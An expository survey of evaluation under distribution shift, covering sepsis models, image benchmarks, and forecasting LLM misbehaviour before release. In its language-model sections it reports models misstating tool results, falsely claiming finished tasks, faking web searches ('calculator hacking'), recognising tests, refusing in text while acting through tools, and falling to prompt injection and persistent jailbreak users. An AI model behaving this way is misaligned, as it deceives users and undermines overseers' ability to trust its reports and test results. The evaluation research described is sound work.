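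The test data should be recent. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) tested 19 language models on 12 collections of dated tasks, such as classifying patents. Predictions of a model's accuracy in the following year had about a third less error when they used its accuracy on the latest year's data instead of its average over all earlier years.

The test also needs enough positive cases. With 100 septic patients, a measured sensitivity of 60% could be off by almost 10 points, no matter how many patients without sepsis the test includes.

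The developer should choose the metric and the alarm threshold before seeing any results, because picking the threshold that works best on the new data is a form of training. A hospital that wants to set its own threshold can choose it using one part of its data and measure the error on the rest.

Applying the same threshold to held-out cases from the training environment can also help show whether the move caused a failure. One of Robalino-Díaz and colleagues' models learned from 1,324 stays in intensive care and predicted death when it put the probability above 50%. In the other collection it predicted no deaths, although 33 of the 110 stays ended in death. The model had the same fault on held-out cases from its own collection, so the move doesn't explain the failure by itself. Only 8.8% of the stays in the model's own collection ended in death, so few patients there were likely to reach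 a probability of 50%.

### The handwriting contest and the second ImageNet

In an early handwriting-recognition contest held by NIST, the American standards institute, census workers wrote the training data and high-school students wrote the official test data. Thomas and colleagues recount that systems with less than 1% error on held-out writing by the census workers did substantially worse on the students' writing. Yann LeCun later made the MNIST digit collection by mixing the two groups, so that the training and test sets each included census workers and students, but no individual writer appeared in both sets. A good score on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that a system will do well on a new group of writers.

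ImageNet, a collection of photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, was for years the standard test for image classifiers. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. If the drop had come from researchers using the old test set for years to choose between models, the newest models should have lost the most. Instead, the ranking hardly changed, and a gain on the old test set went with a larger gain on the new one.

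In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced most of the drop to how Recht and colleagues had picked the images. Recht's team had asked crowd workers whether each candidate image showed the object in question, then matched the new images to the old ones by the share who said yes. With only a few workers per image, this share depended partly on chance.

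Suppose 90% of workers would accept the label of a clear image and 60% would accept that of an unclear one. In the old test set 80% of images are clear, but only 30% of the new candidates are. Among images that 8 out of 10 workers accepted, 87% are clear in the old set but only 41% are clear in the new one, because many unclear images got 8 votes by luck. Matching the two sets by votes therefore makes the new test set harder. After correcting for this effect, Engstrom and colleagues could not explain 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy. Accuracy can therefore fall on new data because of how the testers gathered it, even when they try hard to copy the original procedure.

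### The Epic Sepsis Model, version 1

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from tests at three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three outside studies of the model, covering 11 sites and 922,754 patients, and found a pooled AUROC of 0.65.

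Nine of these sites belong to one hospital network, and even within it the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis had the lowest AUROCs, 0.54 and 0.56. Prevalence alone does not change an AUROC, so these hospitals must have differed from the others in some other way. Perhaps their patients were sicker in general, which would make those with sepsis harder to pick out.

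Each hospital in the study had more than 30,000 patients, so its AUROC is accurate to within 0.02. A prediction for a tenth hospital is much less precise. The nine figures average 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.07. If AUROCs across hospitals follow a bell curve, a 95% interval for the next similar hospital runs from about 0.49 to 0.82, so the model could be useless there or as good as Epic reported. More patients at the same nine hospitals would barely narrow this interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from differences between hospitals.

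The change of hospital may not explain the whole gap between Epic's figures and the pooled 0.65. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) points out that Epic did not use the Sepsis-3 definition to develop the model, so the label changed as well. The model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a model can score well by picking up on that suspicion.

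Ostermayer and colleagues tested the model on 145,885 visits to two public emergency departments in Houston in 2023, using Epic's recommended threshold. Sepsis occurred in 5,433 visits, but it began within six hours after an alarm in only 550 of them, or 10%. (The published sensitivity is 14.7%, but that excludes 1,703 septic patients whose alarms came at other times.) Within the same six-hour window, 7.6% of alarms were correct. The median warning time was zero minutes.

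### Version 2, tuned to each hospital

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each health system can tune on records of its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, all of which had tuned it. The study used the scores the model produced in daily operation.

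| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests. Version 2 fell just short of this range in Michigan, matched it in Oregon and exceeded it in the other two systems. It also did better in every system than version 1, which had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same visits.

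Local tuning is a plausible reason why version 2 held up, but the study cannot confirm this because nobody ran an untuned copy for comparison. Tuning also made the study closer to a held-out test with newer data than to a test in an unfamiliar place, because each health system tested its own slightly different model on later patients from hospitals whose records had helped to fit it. The results are good evidence of how Epic's model performs with local tuning, but very little evidence of how it would perform at a hospital that uses it as delivered.

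The mix of patients probably also raised the AUROC. Wong and colleagues included people who only visited the emergency department, and at Emory and MetroHealth half of all visits lasted about five hours or less. Such patients are easy cases, and they raised the AUROC at Mass General Brigham too. Including them may also explain why version 1 did better in this study than in the earlier ones, which covered patients admitted to hospital. Wong and colleagues suggest that results differ between sites partly because sepsis that begins outside the hospital is easier to predict than sepsis that begins during a stay.

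The threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases varied more between hospitals than the AUROC did. It was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. If Michigan used Emory's threshold, it would catch fewer than 60% of cases, but the shortfall would not show up in its AUROC. Wong and colleagues set each threshold after seeing the results, so their figures don't measure how well a threshold chosen in advance would have worked. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but Oregon had the highest PPV because sepsis is more than three times as common among its patients.

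The study may make the model look better than it is. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if no blood count is available yet, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who became septic during that time. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the share of cases caught there falls from 60% to 42%.

The alarms were also live, so they could have affected the labels. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as septic only if staff order cultures and antibiotics, and an alarm may prompt them to do so. The rate of sepsis stayed the same after version 2 arrived, which suggests that the new alarms had little effect on the labels. But the hospitals had already been acting on version 1's alarms, so the earlier rate would also reflect their effect.

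By Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

### How often performance falls

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 algorithms that researchers had tested on both internal and external data. Performance was lower on the external data for 70 of them (81%). On a scale from 0 to 1, it fell by at least 0.05 for 42 algorithms and by at least 0.10 for 21. About half of the algorithms would do worse on the second test by chance even without distribution shift, so the 81% is weaker evidence than it may seem, but the larger drops are harder to explain by chance.

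A change in equipment alone can make a model perform worse. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 5,478 prostate scans from 13 European centres. The AUROC of models trained on scans from one manufacturer or protocol fell by 0.05 on average when researchers tested them on scans from another.

Patel and colleagues also compared Epic's own figures with outside results for other models:

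| Epic model | Epic's AUROC | Pooled external AUROC | Lowest and highest external result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration index | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.85 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.76 |
| End-of-life care index | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.65 |

The deterioration index, which predicts intensive-care transfers and deaths on ordinary wards, held up well on average. Its worst result came from 500 patients with COVID-19. Two of the three outside studies of the end-of-life index included only cancer patients, who are harder to rank because they are more alike than older adults in general. Among 215,731 older adults, the index reached 0.82, still well below Epic's figure.

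A change in the kind of patient can affect a model's performance more than a change of country. At a hospital in Lucerne, Switzerland, the readmission model had an AUROC of 0.69, close to the 0.71 researchers measured in Denver. At three hospitals in the Duke University system, it scored between 0.72 and 0.76. But in a Duke study of 467 patients receiving antibiotics outside the hospital, it scored 0.51, no better than guessing.

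The performance of a fixed threshold on the end-of-life index also depends on the population. A threshold of 45 identified 63% of deaths among patients with metastatic cancer, with a specificity of 70%, but only 23% of deaths among older adults, with a specificity of 98%.

### Splitting a drop into its causes

A developer who measures a drop in a model's performance can try importance weighting, which takes little work. But if the new cases are unfamiliar or the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, the developer needs new labels or new inputs.

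Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, propose a method called DISDE for telling these situations apart. Let $r_P(x)$ be the model's average loss on training-environment cases with input $x$, and $r_Q(x)$ its average loss on deployment cases with the same input. The two can only be compared for inputs that occur in both environments. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared population $S$ that gives most weight to inputs common in both:

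$$s(x)\;\propto\;\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

The drop then splits into three parts:

$$R_Q(f)-R_P(f)=\underbrace{\mathbb E_S[r_P]-\mathbb E_P[r_P]}_{\text{harder familiar cases}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_S[r_Q-r_P]}_{\text{changed relation}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_Q[r_Q]-\mathbb E_S[r_Q]}_{\text{unfamiliar cases}}$$

The developer estimates the parts with a classifier that tells the two environments apart, like the one used to estimate $D$. The developer takes an even mix of cases from both environments and weights each training case by the classifier's probability that it came from deployment, and each deployment case by the probability that it came from training. Cases that the classifier cannot assign to either environment count most. The method needs labelled cases from deployment, but fewer than training a new model would.

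Cai and colleagues tried this on models that use census data to predict whether a person has a job. The table gives each part of the drop in percentage points.

| Training data and test population | Harder familiar cases | Changed relation | Unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, tested on Maryland | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
| Only people up to 25, tested on all ages | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
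| Too many people up to 25, tested on all ages | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |

In the first experiment, accuracy fell from 70% in West Virginia to 61% in Maryland, mostly because the relation between the inputs and employment changed. The researchers had deliberately left education out of the inputs, and people in Maryland are more educated on average, so someone with the same recorded inputs has a different chance of having a job there. When the researchers added education and retrained on West Virginia alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. In the second experiment, the method correctly attributed the drop in accuracy to unfamiliar cases, and training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

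The third result is less clear. Reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%, although the largest part of the drop was again attributed to unfamiliar cases, for which the usual remedy is new data. Cai and colleagues chose reweighting because the part attributed to familiar cases was larger than in the second experiment and the training data included every age. They acknowledge that the line between the two parts can be somewhat arbitrary.

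The split also depends on the method. In the pedestrian detector example, the images could be grouped only by time of day. If the detector's night-time error rises from 20% on the test images to 30% on the delivery fleet's unlit roads, its overall error rises from 2.9% to 16%, or by 13.1 points, because the fleet also does half its driving after dark.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a common two-way split that changes the mix of cases first and the relation second. For the detector, this split attributes 8.1 points to more night driving and 5.0 to harder nights. DISDE uses a shared population in which only 12% of images were taken at night, and attributes 1.3 points to harder familiar cases, 1.2 to a changed relation and 10.6 to unfamiliar cases. Both sets of figures are correct, and they differ because a 10-point rise in night-time error adds more to the average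 error in a population with more night images. The developer can use a split to decide what to try next, and then check whether the remedy works.

Another option is to average over every order in which the causes could have changed. For the detector, this attributes 10.35 points to the mix and 2.75 to harder nights. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of average for models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans. The data came from 53 patients, four centres and seven experts who had drawn the correct outlines. When the test used a different expert from the training data, differences in drawing accounted for 7.4 points of lost overlap and differences in the images for 1.6. When the test used a different centre, the images accounted for 6.5 points and the drawing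 for 2.6. The standard deviations were between 6 and 9 points, so these averages would be a poor guide to any single case. Separating the two causes is still useful, because a hospital whose experts draw lesions differently should first agree on how to draw them, and a new scanner setting would not help.

An average can also hide a group for which the model has become much worse. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* proposes splitting the drop in performance into parts and then searching for such groups. A domain expert sets the minimum group size and the minimum drop in advance.

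*Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites work by Liu and others, which found that changes in the relation between inputs and labels were the main cause of lost performance across many real examples. If this is typical, reweighting old data will often recover less performance than hoped.

### When accuracy in one environment predicts accuracy in another

External tests would matter less for choosing between models if the best model in the ordinary held-out test were also the best elsewhere. This is often the case. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues plotted the accuracy of many image classifiers in the training environment against their accuracy in a new one. For a variety of shifts, the points lay close to a rising straight line. (They first stretched both scales near 0% and 100%, so that an improvement from 98% to 99% counts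 for more than one from 50% to 51%.)

LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2024), in *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, found a similar line for models that locate objects in photographs, and proved that one must appear under certain conditions. In a simple case, the outcome is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. The training data reveal the correct weights, and the models differ only in a factor $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, by which they multiply those weights. Their squared errors are

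$$R_P=(1-\alpha)^2a+\sigma_P^2,\qquad R_Q=(1-\alpha)^2b+\sigma_Q^2$$

where $a$ and $b$ measure how strongly the outcome varies with the inputs in each environment, and $\sigma_P^2$ and $\sigma_Q^2$ are the noise. Eliminating $\alpha$ gives a straight line:

$$R_Q=\sigma_Q^2+\frac{b}{a}\big(R_P-\sigma_P^2\big)$$

The line appears because the models differ in only one respect, and an improvement in that respect helps in both environments.

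When models differ in how much they use a shortcut, higher accuracy in training can mean lower accuracy elsewhere. In the two-cue example, suppose each model follows the shortcut in a share $t$ of the cases where the cues disagree, and the stable cue in the rest. Its accuracy is then $0.80+0.15t$ in training and $0.80-0.70t$ in deployment. The models again lie on a straight line, but this one slopes downwards. Each point of accuracy gained in training lowers deployment accuracy by 4.7 points, so a developer who chooses the model with the best held-out test score gets the worst one for deployment.

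Miller and colleagues found a weaker relation between accuracy in training and accuracy elsewhere for some artificially corrupted images and for tissue slides from different hospitals. The relation is also of little use for comparing models with nearly the same accuracy in training, such as 50 retrained copies of one classifier that differed mainly on pixelated images.

Even when models that are more accurate in the training environment are also consistently more accurate in the new one, that pattern only helps a developer choose between models. Accuracy is usually lower in the new environment, and the developer cannot know how much lower without testing at least a few models on labelled cases from it.

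### Estimating error without correct answers

Several methods try to estimate a model's accuracy on new cases without labeling them. One uses the model's confidence. Suppose a model is right on 90% of held-out cases, and its confidence is above 0.7 on 90% of held-out cases. If its confidence is above 0.7 on only 75% of the new cases, the method estimates its accuracy on them at 75%. Another method alters each new input slightly and counts how often the prediction stays the same.

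A third approach compares models with each other. When plotting neural networks' accuracy in one environment against their accuracy in another gives a straight line, plotting the rates at which pairs of networks agree often gives nearly the same line. A developer can check whether two networks agree without knowing the correct answers, and so can estimate the line from unlabelled data.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ten such methods on 29 test collections, using 1,444 trained models. For each collection they ranked the models by estimated performance and by actual accuracy, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. These are the results for the three methods above on six of the collections:

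| Test data | Confidence | Stability under small changes | Agreement between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs with artificial corruption | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Photographs with new backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 |
| Faces, worst-served group | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
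| Chest X-rays, worst-served group | 0.05 | −0.79 | −0.53 |

The methods work very well on artificially corrupted data, which most earlier research had used to test them. On the chest X-rays, two of the three methods tended to predict the best performance for the models that performed worst. The agreement method also failed on the tissue slides, as one would expect from the weak relation Miller and colleagues had found there.

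Yu and colleagues attribute the failures in the worst-served groups to overconfidence caused by shortcuts. Most blond people in the face collection's training data are women, so models are confidently wrong about blond men. In the two-cue example, a method that subtracts the fall in average confidence from the training accuracy would estimate 87% accuracy when the true accuracy is 10%. To check their explanation, Yu and colleagues tried five methods on single categories of another image collection, where no strong shortcut defined the groups. The correlations averaged between 0.64 and 0.79, which supports the explanation, although the images also differed.

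A high correlation is also not enough for most deployers. A method could rank 100 models perfectly while overestimating each one's accuracy by 20 points. A hospital with one sepsis model needs to know that model's error, which a ranking doesn't provide.

A sharp fall in estimated accuracy is a good reason to collect labels quickly. Labels are still needed when the estimate holds steady, because concept shift can occur without a visible change in the inputs.

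## Predicting how a language model will behave after release

A hospital can measure a sepsis model's error on its own patients before it switches on the alarms. The developer of a new chatbot has no such data before release, because the deployment environment $Q$ consists of conversations that people will have with the model later. Developers usually want to know how often the model will misbehave in these conversations, for example by inventing facts or helping with a crime. They have traditionally relied on collections of test prompts, which differ from $Q$ in several ways.

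### Why test prompts differ from real use

Test authors write prompts for the failures they can think of. In November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 began using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, a failure OpenAI was not tracking at the time. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) calls this calculator hacking.

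Many test prompts are also deliberately hard. OpenAI tests new models on a set of real messages that made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.4 produced forbidden sexual content on 6.7% of the hard prompts for that category, but in about 0.11% of ordinary replies. It never gave forbidden help with non-violent crime on the hard prompts, but it did in 0.011% of ordinary replies. Hard prompts are useful for finding weaknesses, but their failure rates are not estimates of how often a model will fail in ordinary use.

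Tests also go out of date, because users ask about events and software newer than the test questions. Many models now act as agents, which send e-mails, edit files or run programs through commands known as tool calls. Cartagena (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models and found cases in all of them where the model refused a harmful request in its text but carried it out through tool calls. The study still found 219 such cases when the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or deployer gives a model, stressed safety. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts to compare refusals in chat with tool calls. A model's refusal rate in chat was a poor guide to the safety of its tool calls, with a mismatch in up to 66% of the requests it refused in chat.

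Finally, models can often recognise a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own conversations and asked whether each was real use or a test. It classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the records from every group of traditional tests. Many of these were recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions. The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about how someone might be checking or grading it. These appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of the records from two groups of tests for misbehaviour. A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently in it, so these rates do not measure how far test results differ from behaviour after release. But it might, so a developer can't assume that a model that behaves well in such tests will behave as well after release.

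### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's alternative is **deployment simulation**, which reuses conversations that people had with the previous model. For a new model $X$ and a previous model $Y$, it has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of messages that users sent to $Y$. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have $X$ write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
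4. Settle the list of misbehaviours and a grading procedure for each one, then count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with $X$ and compare the results with the forecasts.

The method assumes that people will send the new model much the same messages as the old one. It measures how $X$ answers those messages directly, so it doesn't need to make assumptions about the answers. Models also have trouble telling the replayed conversations from real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, about the same share as for real conversations.

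Williams and colleagues studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden content, such as harassment, and deceptive conduct, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, did the grading. The data left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, so the forecasts apply to only part of ChatGPT's use.

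### How accurate the forecasts were

The simplest forecast is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. OpenAI had hard prompts for nine kinds of forbidden content and compared each kind across three changes of model, which gave 27 comparisons. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these 13 changes (92%), and the hard prompts predicted 7 (54%). The difference was smaller over all 27 comparisons, where the simulation was right about 20 and the hard prompts about 16. Three of the hard prompts' six misses on the larger changes were about extremist content. No model had produced any in response to the hard prompts, so the score was zero for every model and could not show a change.

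Forecasting the rate itself is harder. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting as fact what its reasoning says is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
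| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast almost exactly matched the threefold increase in misstated tool results. The last forecast was that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but its rate tripled, making the forecast 21 times too low.

Williams and colleagues preregistered a comparison between the simulation and the simplest forecast, that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They scored both by log loss. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher, so it showed no overall gain. The published rates give a median error of about 1.5-fold for either method. A few common misbehaviours contribute most to the average loss. Without the category in the fourth row of the table, the simulation would have had the lower average loss.

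The simulation beat the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. OpenAI reasonably considers the large changes the most important to predict, but a developer finds out which rates changed a lot only after release. Dividing the categories this way also favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is always wrong by at least 1.5-fold in the first group and by less in the second.

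Across 60 forecasts over three releases, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This figure also sounds better than it is, because some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others and remain so from one model to the next. Copying the previous model's rates would therefore also give a high correlation.

The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Nobody could have fitted the new forecasts to the results, but a manager deciding whether to release the model would have had only the first forecasts. Those did not clearly beat rate estimates based on hard prompts (p = 0.13), but the new forecasts did (p = 0.006). The advantage of the new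 forecasts shrank (p = 0.047) when the team corrected mistakes it had found after seeing the outcomes.

### Changed conversations and an unfaithful test environment

A forecast can fail because people send the new model different messages, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions in which the model is used. To separate these two causes, Williams and colleagues reran the simulation after the release with messages that people had sent to GPT-5.4.

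Let $r(X)$ be the real rate of a misbehaviour after release, $r(X\to Y)$ the simulated rate on messages to the old model, and $r(X\to X)$ the simulated rate on messages to the new one. Then

$$\frac{r(X)}{r(X\to Y)}=\underbrace{\frac{r(X\to X)}{r(X\to Y)}}_{\text{changed conversations}}\times\underbrace{\frac{r(X)}{r(X\to X)}}_{\text{unfaithful environment}}$$

Suppose the forecast is 10 per 100,000, the simulation on new messages gives 20, and the real rate is 16. The change in conversations doubled the simulated rate, and the simulation overstated the real rate by a quarter. The two errors partly cancel, so the real rate is only 1.6 times the forecast.

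In a perfect simulation, the second factor would be 1, apart from chance, because the same model receives the same kind of messages. For GPT-5.4 it was often far from 1, and it accounted for most of the largest errors. The changed conversations alone would have produced no error larger than about 2.5-fold, so for calculator hacking the unfaithful environment must have contributed a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from that used to serve ChatGPT's users, a mismatch they have since corrected.

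This is encouraging for OpenAI, since a developer can fix its own simulator but can't stop people from changing what they ask. However, the four models were successive versions of one product. People could have quite different conversations with a model that has a major new ability, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work.

Deployment is harder to simulate faithfully when a model uses tools. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For coding agents, the researchers therefore used a second language model to imitate the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with GPT-5.4 to simulate GPT-5.5. At first, a judge based on GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated run for the real one in 11.6% of pairs. The share rose to 49.5%,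 close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the second model could consult the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. A stronger judge might still spot differences.

The method is likely to miss rare failures. OpenAI says that in its experiments the method could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it. To look for such failures, developers still need to test the model with hard prompts and deliberate attacks before release and monitor it afterwards.

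New kinds of misbehaviour are also easy to miss. Williams and colleagues report that their automated search would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but they ran the search after the release, and calculator hacking is a single, fairly common example. For GPT-5.4, they found nothing new in about 700,000 real conversations. If the search always notices a type of misbehaviour that appears at least ten times, this result rules out new types more common than about 3 in 100,000 conversations.

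### How test results age

Outside auditors do not have OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, and the simulation identified which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons. That is better than guessing and may be useful to an auditor with no alternative. The age of the conversations is probably one reason for the larger error, and WildChat's users may also differ from today's.

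Thomas and colleagues measured the effect of age directly with their 19 models and 12 collections of dated tasks. Predicting the next year's score from the average of all earlier years gave a mean error of 3.1 points out of 100. Using only the latest year reduced the error to 2.0, and Chronos-2, a general-purpose forecasting program, did slightly better at 1.9.

Scores may rise or fall with age, so a developer cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. Two versions of GPT-5.6 were worse at identifying which source a passage cited when the scientific papers were more recent, but better at answering questions about more recent news.

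Predicting a month's score from the average of all earlier months gave a mean error of 2.2 points, compared with 1.7 using only the latest month and 1.3 using Chronos-2. A single month's score is noisier than an average, so it helps to combine several months and give the recent ones more weight. Using the latest month instead of the average helped more on LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated collection of programming problems, where it reduced the error from 15.5 points to 8.5.

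Old results can also lead a deployer to choose the wrong model. In one collection, models had to assign scientific papers to subject categories. For each of the 11 years tested, Llama 3.1 70B had the best average over past years, but in 10 of those 11 years the best model was a version of Qwen3 32B that reasons at length before answering. The averages still included many years from before Qwen3 overtook Llama.

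However, the latest score is not always the best basis for choosing a model. With monthly data, using the latest score instead of the long-run average gave better predictions of scores but identified the best model less often. If one month's questions are easy, every model's score rises, which affects the forecasts but not the ranking. Most of the gain from using the latest month came from such changes shared by all models. After Thomas and colleagues removed them, the reduction in error from using the latest month fell from 20% to 3%.

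These scores are from fixed tasks, and most of the gains are only a point or two. Measured rates of misbehaviour may go out of date faster. In OpenAI's data, a misbehaviour's rate typically varied more during one model's deployment than it changed from one model to the next. Some of this variation arose because OpenAI changed the system prompt and other settings during that time.

### The model, its software and its context

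Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that a test of a model can't settle how a product built on it will behave. They write the behaviour as

$$B=f(M,S,C)$$

where $M$ is the model, $S$ is the software around it (including the system prompt, memory and tools) and $C$ is the context, such as the users, the task and the supervision. Their example is two medical assistants that use the same model. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the answer. The other requires the model to ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies first. The two products behave differently, and no test of the model alone could reveal the difference.

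This argument is logically hard to dispute, but it leaves open how much $S$ and $C$ matter in practice. If a model behaved the same way in any software, testing it once would be enough. Vishwarupe and colleagues compared three models in four setups, with 180 conversations in all, and scored from 0 to 2 how well the answers helped users check them. Adding instructions to provide this help raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to 2.00, which is unsurprising. But GPT-4o, a much older model, scored 0.33 in every setup, and Llama 4 Scout's score changed little. A deployer therefore can't assume that a safeguard tested with one model will work with another. With about 15 conversations per model and setup, the study could have missed small effects.

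A larger test comes from Reflection, a company that develops models for anyone to download. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) measures resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an e-mail or web page that an agent will read. The company ran 11 models in its own agent software, with and without a short policy in the system prompt to ignore instructions found in such material. These are the shares of 949 attacks that succeeded against four of the models:

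| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Inkling is more vulnerable than GPT-OSS without the policy but safer with it, and the same reversal occurred in a second set of attacks. A deployer who planned to use the policy but compared the two models without it would choose the less safe one. The test used one fixed form of attack, so it didn't measure how well the policy would work against attackers who adapt to it.

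A model that never takes a harmful action in one kind of test may do so in another. Reflection tested agents in two ways. In fixed tests, each model continued a prepared record that had reached a dangerous decision. In interactive tests, another model played a malicious user who began with a legitimate request and kept pressing for something harmful. Eight of 13 models never complied in the fixed tests. In the interactive tests, the same eight complied in 4.4% to 37.0% of cases, and Beam did so in 14.5%. The interactive tests also used different scenarios and counted a partial step towards the harm as a failure, so persistence may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a perfect score on the fixed tests was little help in predicting which of the eight models would resist a determined user.

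One practical objection to Vishwarupe and colleagues is that nobody can test every combination of model, software and context, and developers need comparable scores. They reply that researchers could agree on a few standard setups and report results for each. Another objection is that companies already measure their products in use. Vishwarupe and colleagues respond that clicks and retention show whether a product serves the company's goals, not whether users can check its answers. Their review of 16 well-known tests supports part of this response, since none of the tests scored how well an answer helps the user verify it. Critics could fairly say that this criterion comes from research on human-computer interaction and that the tests were never meant to measure it. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that other criteria would give a different picture.

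Deployment simulation partly answers the second objection, because it measures misbehaviour in a product rather than clicks. Its largest error also supports their main claim, since the simulator and ChatGPT ran the same GPT-5.4, yet the difference in surroundings changed the rate of calculator hacking at least eightfold. Testing a model alone is still useful for comparing versions or finding faults that recur in many setups. But a deployer who changes the system prompt or adds a tool is no longer running the system that the developer tested.

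### Safety training in chat and behaviour in agent tasks

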